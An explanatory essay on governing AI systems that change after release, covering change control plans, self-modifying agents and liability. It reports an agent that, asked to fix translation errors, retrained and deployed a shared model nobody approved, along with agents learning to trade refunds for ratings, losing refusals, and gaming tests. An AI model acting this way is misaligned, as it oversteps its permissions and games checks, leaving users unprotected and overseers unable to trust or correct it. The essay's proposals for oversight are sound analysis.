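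The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a useful test of whether change control plans could work for chatbots. Suppose OpenAI had needed a plan, and the plan let it train on thumbs-up ratings as long as offline tests and an A/B test showed no decline. The update would have passed, because none of those tests measured sycophancy, and a regulator might not have thought to ask for one that did. Approval in advance can't make up for a missing test, and tests are more likely to be missing for products that do many things.

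A plan could work better for one narrow part of a general system. Cursor could, for example, define in advance how Tab may change when it offers a suggestion. The plan could require each version to keep the acceptance rate above a set level and to suggest no more insecure code than the original. Composer would need a much longer plan because its work is much broader. For an ordinary chatbot, a developer could seek advance approval for specific updates, such as adding a language, and leave personality changes to a full review.

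The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models depend on what a model can do rather than what it is for. CERRE cites July 2025 guidelines under which a company that modifies someone else's model may become its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The table compares this trigger with the other two.

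| Rules | Starting point | What triggers new duties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | The authorised device and its plan | A significant change outside the plan, or one that does not follow its methods | Usually a new application |
| EU high-risk systems | The first conformity assessment | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | A new conformity assessment |
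| EU general-purpose models | The original model | A significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk | The company that made the change may take on a provider's duties |

A trigger based on capability suits general-purpose models better, because it doesn't require anyone to name a single purpose. It would catch an update that made a model much better at, say, finding security flaws, but it could miss a change in personality like the one in the GPT-4o update. A developer that uses capability to decide when to repeat its tests should also have a trigger for changes in behaviour, such as a rise in sycophancy or a fall in refusals.

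All three triggers apply mainly to individual changes, which is a weakness for a system that changes every few hours. CERRE suggests that EU regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. It presents this as an option to weigh against the cost to companies, and argues that routine updates should generally stay outside the rule. For a system that learns from its users, the risk of drift justifies the cost of periodic checks.

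## Changes an AI system makes to itself

Some AI systems can now start a change themselves, by retraining the model they run on, editing its weights, or rewriting their own notes and tools. A change control plan, however, assumes that a company decides when to change its product.

An organisation may have good reasons to let an agent train models and to let it release software. An agent with both permissions still needs separate approval to change the model that every user receives, and that approval has to come from someone who is responsible for all of those users.

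### Self-initiated change

A change is self-initiated if the system chooses what to learn or starts the update, and no person has approved that change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improvement as an update that the system both obtains and commits. Separating these two steps is useful because an agent that trains a new checkpoint and leaves it in a folder hasn't yet changed anything for users.

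Composer's five-hour cycle is largely automatic but not self-initiated, because Cursor chose the reward, the data and the tests. A change that follows an approved change control plan isn't self-initiated either. Developers also use models to improve other models. Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI* describes how Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours developing a training method that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 behave better. People chose the problems, supplied the computing power and judged the results. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*, the Chinese company MiniMax had its M2.7 model help develop itself, but researchers stepped in for critical decisions.

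### An agent that replaced its own model

Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, reports an experiment in which no person made that decision. Irregular, a lab that tests the security of AI systems, used two copies of an open-weights model (a model whose weights anyone can download), both loaded from the same checkpoint. One copy powered a coding agent. The other powered an application that the agent maintained, which translated plain English into "kelp", a query language Irregular had invented. The application initially got every test query wrong.

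Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers to kelp queries, asked it to make sure the application handled those queries, and mentioned that it had full shell access, so it could run any command. The request did not mention training or releasing a model. The agent traced the wrong answers to the shared model, retrained that model and put the new version into service. This changed both the application and every future instance of the agent.

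Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the problem had a clear fix in the application itself. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

Fine-tuning is a normal way to teach a model an unfamiliar language, so the agent's choice was reasonable engineering, but the update also created a privacy risk. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports that Irregular had planted six invented values in the training data. The new model could reproduce three of them (an API key, an email address and a home address) without access to the original data. If the values had been real, deleting the source file would no longer have been enough to protect them.

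In another test, Irregular trained the model to refuse questions about fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. The agent retrained the model, which stopped refusing those questions. This result is less surprising, because the agent had been asked to reduce refusals. But the change affected every service that used the model, including any whose owners wanted to keep the rule.

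### How far the result extends

The experiment shows that an agent can make this kind of change while doing ordinary maintenance. It can't show how often agents do so in real organisations, because Irregular made the change possible by giving the agent the weights, the training tools, a way to release the result and a task that retraining could solve. An agent that reaches Claude or ChatGPT only through an API can't replace the weights behind it. The experiment also doesn't establish that a model would lose its refusals about weapons as easily as it lost a rule about fictional competitors.

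Irregular argues that the arrangement is becoming more common, as organisations run capable open models themselves to save money and keep control of their data. Any organisation can check whether its own agents have the same combination of access, and can decide that they shouldn't have it without knowing how often they would misuse it.

### SEAL

In Irregular's experiment, the agent decided to train. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT studied whether a model can also learn how to teach itself in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). In their method, SEAL, the model reads a passage, writes notes about it, such as facts that follow from the text, and then trains on those notes. In some tasks it also chooses training settings, such as the learning rate. Zweiger compares the notes to a "study sheet" in an interview with MIT News.

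SEAL has two loops. In the inner loop, the model with weights θ reads a passage C, writes notes N, and fine-tunes on them to get new weights:

θ′ = SFT(θ, N),

where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. The updated model then answers questions about C without seeing the passage. In the outer loop, the researchers reward notes that led to better answers, which trains the model to write more notes like them. The reward therefore depends on how useful the notes were for learning, not on how good they look.

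Zweiger and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia-style passages with a model of 7 billion weights. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
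| The passage and the model's own notes, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The small model's notes were about as useful as those of the much larger GPT-4.1 for single passages, and more useful for 200 together.

In a separate test on visual puzzles, a model with 1 billion weights chose how to vary the examples and how to train on them. It made five attempts at each of eight puzzles, and 72.5% of these attempts succeeded, compared with 20% before it had learned to choose and 0% without a weight update. However, the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right training, and a method designed by people solved all of them.

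When SEAL's model learned one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, though they did not collapse. SEAL is also slow. Testing a single set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds, so a round with 50 passages and five sets of notes for each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one at a time.

SEAL is only partly self-initiated, because the researchers choose the passages, define the reward and supply the questions. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions, which would let it learn from material that comes without them. This would remove an important check, because a model that misread a passage could write mistaken notes and then write questions that reward the same mistake.

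### Editing weights without training

In November 2026 several teams let models edit their own weights directly. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion weights its graded answers to mathematics problems and tools for reading and changing its weights, but blocked ordinary training. Eight sessions included a check on reserved problems. The model withdrew its edit in five of them and submitted an edit in the other three. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems by 6.6 percentage points. Smaller models in the same family did badly, and one with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

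In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) got large gains from a much smaller model, with 0.8 billion weights. Its best version answered 62.2% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, up from 11.8%. But the model showed little understanding of its own edits. When the researchers listed its layers in order, 62% of its valid edits went to the first one. It explained one successful edit as undoing a multiplication, but the edit actually repeated that multiplication. Its entire explanation for another was a sentence about the price of a chair, copied from a practice answer. In one comparison, random edits did about as well on the school problems, though not on harder ones.

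The difference between the two studies probably has a lot to do with how each chose which edits to keep. Fan and colleagues let the smaller models decide, while Ling and colleagues used a fixed program that rejected edits unless they improved the practice score. Even with that program, in one version of the experiment, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on other questions. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) also used a fixed, hidden test to select edits over five generations. The score on that test rose by 2.50 points, but the score on problems not used for selection rose by only 1.45.

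An advantage of direct edits over training is that a person can read the code that made them and reverse the edits exactly. But reading the code doesn't show what effects an edit will have, and the model's explanation may be wrong, so anyone who approves such a change should rely on tests that the model can't alter. Fan and colleagues recommend that developers evaluate every self-made model for safety as well as performance, and that a person confirm it before use.

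### Agents that learn from their own experience

Agents can also change themselves without altering their weights. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied how agents change their model, memory, tools and workflow (the steps they follow) as they gain experience. It found that safety could decline with changes to any of the four.

**Memory.** A coding agent built on a large Qwen model summarised lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming work. Before it had these lessons, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With them, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

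Memory can also cause a sudden change. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved well until round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Each test used only ten queries, so the exact timing is uncertain, but the logs make this explanation plausible. Because a single conversation can cause such a change, a monthly review could easily miss it.

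**Tools.** Eight models each wrote a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task with a security risk. On average, 65.5% of these cases ended unsafely, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. In another example, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer records, then reused it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes, which can help identify patients.

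An agent improved its coding by changing its workflow to produce three answers and combine them. The change looked harmless, but the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous.

Models that trained on tasks they had written themselves became less safe, even when the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

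Simple instructions helped with the other problems, but not enough:

| Instruction | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat memories as references, not rules | Harmful code requests that succeeded | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| The same | Cases where the agent put past ratings ahead of people's interests | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Check outside software before turning it into a tool | Malicious software that a Qwen model refused | 7.3% | 69.0% |
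| Consider safety when combining answers | Harmful code requests that succeeded | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Some of this evidence comes from artificial cases. For example, the researchers wrote the past experiences by hand for 40 of the tests, so the results show what a misleading history can do but not how often agents acquire one. *SEABench* (2026) argues that the existing safety tests used in earlier work overlook how an agent's behaviour depends on context and develops over long periods. It introduces a benchmark for agents that revise their own memory, skills and controller files (their operating instructions) while their weights stay fixed, and tries to establish which failures those revisions caused. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the safety of reusing experience as largely unexplored.

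### Permission to train and permission to deploy

Suppose a company runs a translation tool, a customer service chatbot, a personnel assistant and a coding agent on one shared model. The translation tool's manager lets the agent train models because it sometimes needs to run experiments, and release software because it fixes bugs. Each permission is sensible, but together they let the agent retrain the shared model and release the new version. That would change the answers customers and staff get from the chatbot and the personnel assistant, which the manager doesn't run.

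The manager did not authorise this change by asking for a fix and giving the agent full access. Having access to a system doesn't mean the agent is allowed to change it. The manager couldn't have authorised the change even by asking for it explicitly, because the other services belong to other people. Irregular similarly describes training and deployment as together producing changes that nobody had separately authorised.

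A company could separate the two permissions as follows:

1. The agent trains a candidate model in a place that no live service uses.
2. A testing system that the agent can't edit compares the candidate with the current model, using tests from every service that shares it. It also checks for private details from the training data.
3. The person responsible for the shared model decides whether to release it. The agent's own account can't replace the live version.

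The testing system has to be independent because agents sometimes cheat. In the Anthropic research that Digital Trends describes, monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 automated runs, including attempts to game the tests.

The main objections to requiring approval are that it slows down repairs and that a busy person may approve whatever the agent proposes. Limiting how far a change can spread would help with both problems. If the agent put what it learned about kelp in an adapter that only the translator loads, the translator's manager could approve the change without involving anyone else. The coding agent should also run on its own pinned version, so that fixing an application never changes the agent itself. In an emergency, the agent could restore a previously approved version but not release a new one.

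### An agent that edits its own notes

Claude Code writes notes from users' corrections, and nobody approves them individually. Users approve this kind of change by leaving the feature on, but Claude Code decides what to write. Under a strict reading of the definition, every note is a self-initiated change. Saving a note also takes the place of both training and deployment, because the next session loads it automatically.

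Requiring approval for every note would make the feature almost useless. If a programmer's agent notes that a project uses pnpm, the note affects only that programmer, who can read and delete it. General permission is enough here. The principle still applies, because the person who gave permission is the person the change affects.

When a customer service agent saves a note based on one customer's rating, the note changes how the agent treats the next customer, who never agreed to it and can't read it. If several instances share a store of notes, one agent's notes can also pass its values on to the others. Someone other than the agent should therefore approve notes before they affect other people, perhaps in batches.

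Some personal notes need approval too. A note such as "skip the tests" or "payments to this account don't need confirmation" removes a check that someone else may depend on. An agent should not be able to use its notes to expand its own permissions, however few people the notes affect. Saved tools should get the same review as any other code, and another review before the agent uses them on a different kind of data.

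### Who answers for learned behaviour

Even with these controls, a system may learn something harmful after release, and someone will have to pay for the damage. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) gives an example. A developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent then uses it for some time and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients.

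Wilf-Townsend explains why it is difficult to choose among the three, but doesn't pick one. Developers now understand their models best and control what the models can do, so they are the obvious people to hold responsible. Learning after release would give more of that control to users, who usually know much less. It would also weaken rules that apply to models above a certain amount of training computation, since a model could gain abilities after anyone had measured it.

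In a 2026 column for Mint, a partner at the law firm Trilegal proposes a clearer division of liability. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive later learning. Once they had, their liability would end "at the meter", as an electricity company's does. Deployers would be strictly liable for any harm, meaning they would have to pay even if they had taken every precaution. The column imagines a law firm that alone decides what its model learns from. The model learns from all the firm's work and becomes very good at finding loopholes that criminals could use.

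The case for holding developers liable is that they can build limits into the learning process before anyone uses it, but they may never see what happens once it is in use. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, had no part in Irregular's experiment and couldn't have stopped the agent. Unlimited liability might also discourage developers from releasing open models at all. The proposal in Mint avoids this, but depends on safeguards that nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The fixes that Shao's team tried only partly restored safety. Few developers could meet a standard that required lasting safeguards, while a standard of reasonable effort would leave deployers to bear the cost when the safeguards fail.

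The electricity comparison also has a weakness, because a deployer's data can alter the model itself, while a household's wiring doesn't alter what the power station produces. If the developer hosts the model and runs the updates, as Cursor does, it still controls much of what happens "beyond the meter".

Deployers choose where to use a system, what it can learn from and what it can change. Strict liability would give them a strong reason to be careful, and an injured person wouldn't have to prove which precaution the deployer had missed. But a small clinic might have to pay for a fault in a learning method it had no way to inspect. Strict liability also does little to deter a company that can't pay damages.

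**Users.** A user who deliberately trains a model to break the law should answer for the result, as Wilf-Townsend suggests. Blaming someone who changed a model by accident is much harder to justify. The insurance agent may not have known that ordinary work was training the model. Users who cause harm on purpose can be hard to find or unable to pay, so holding them liable won't always be enough.

The best starting point is to hold the deployer responsible to the people harmed, and let the deployer recover money from the developer if the developer ran the updates or made misleading claims about the safeguards. In the insurance example, the software company would pay first if it had switched on learning and offered the tool to insurance agents. The agent would still have to obey discrimination law, but wouldn't have to pay for a technical fault that nobody had explained.

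This arrangement requires evidence of where the fault began. If the software company has kept the version it released, investigators can run the rejected clients' applications through both that version and the current one. If only the current version discriminates, learning after release probably caused the problem. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuously monitoring each user's version could threaten privacy, but comparing saved versions after a complaint would reveal much less about everyone else.
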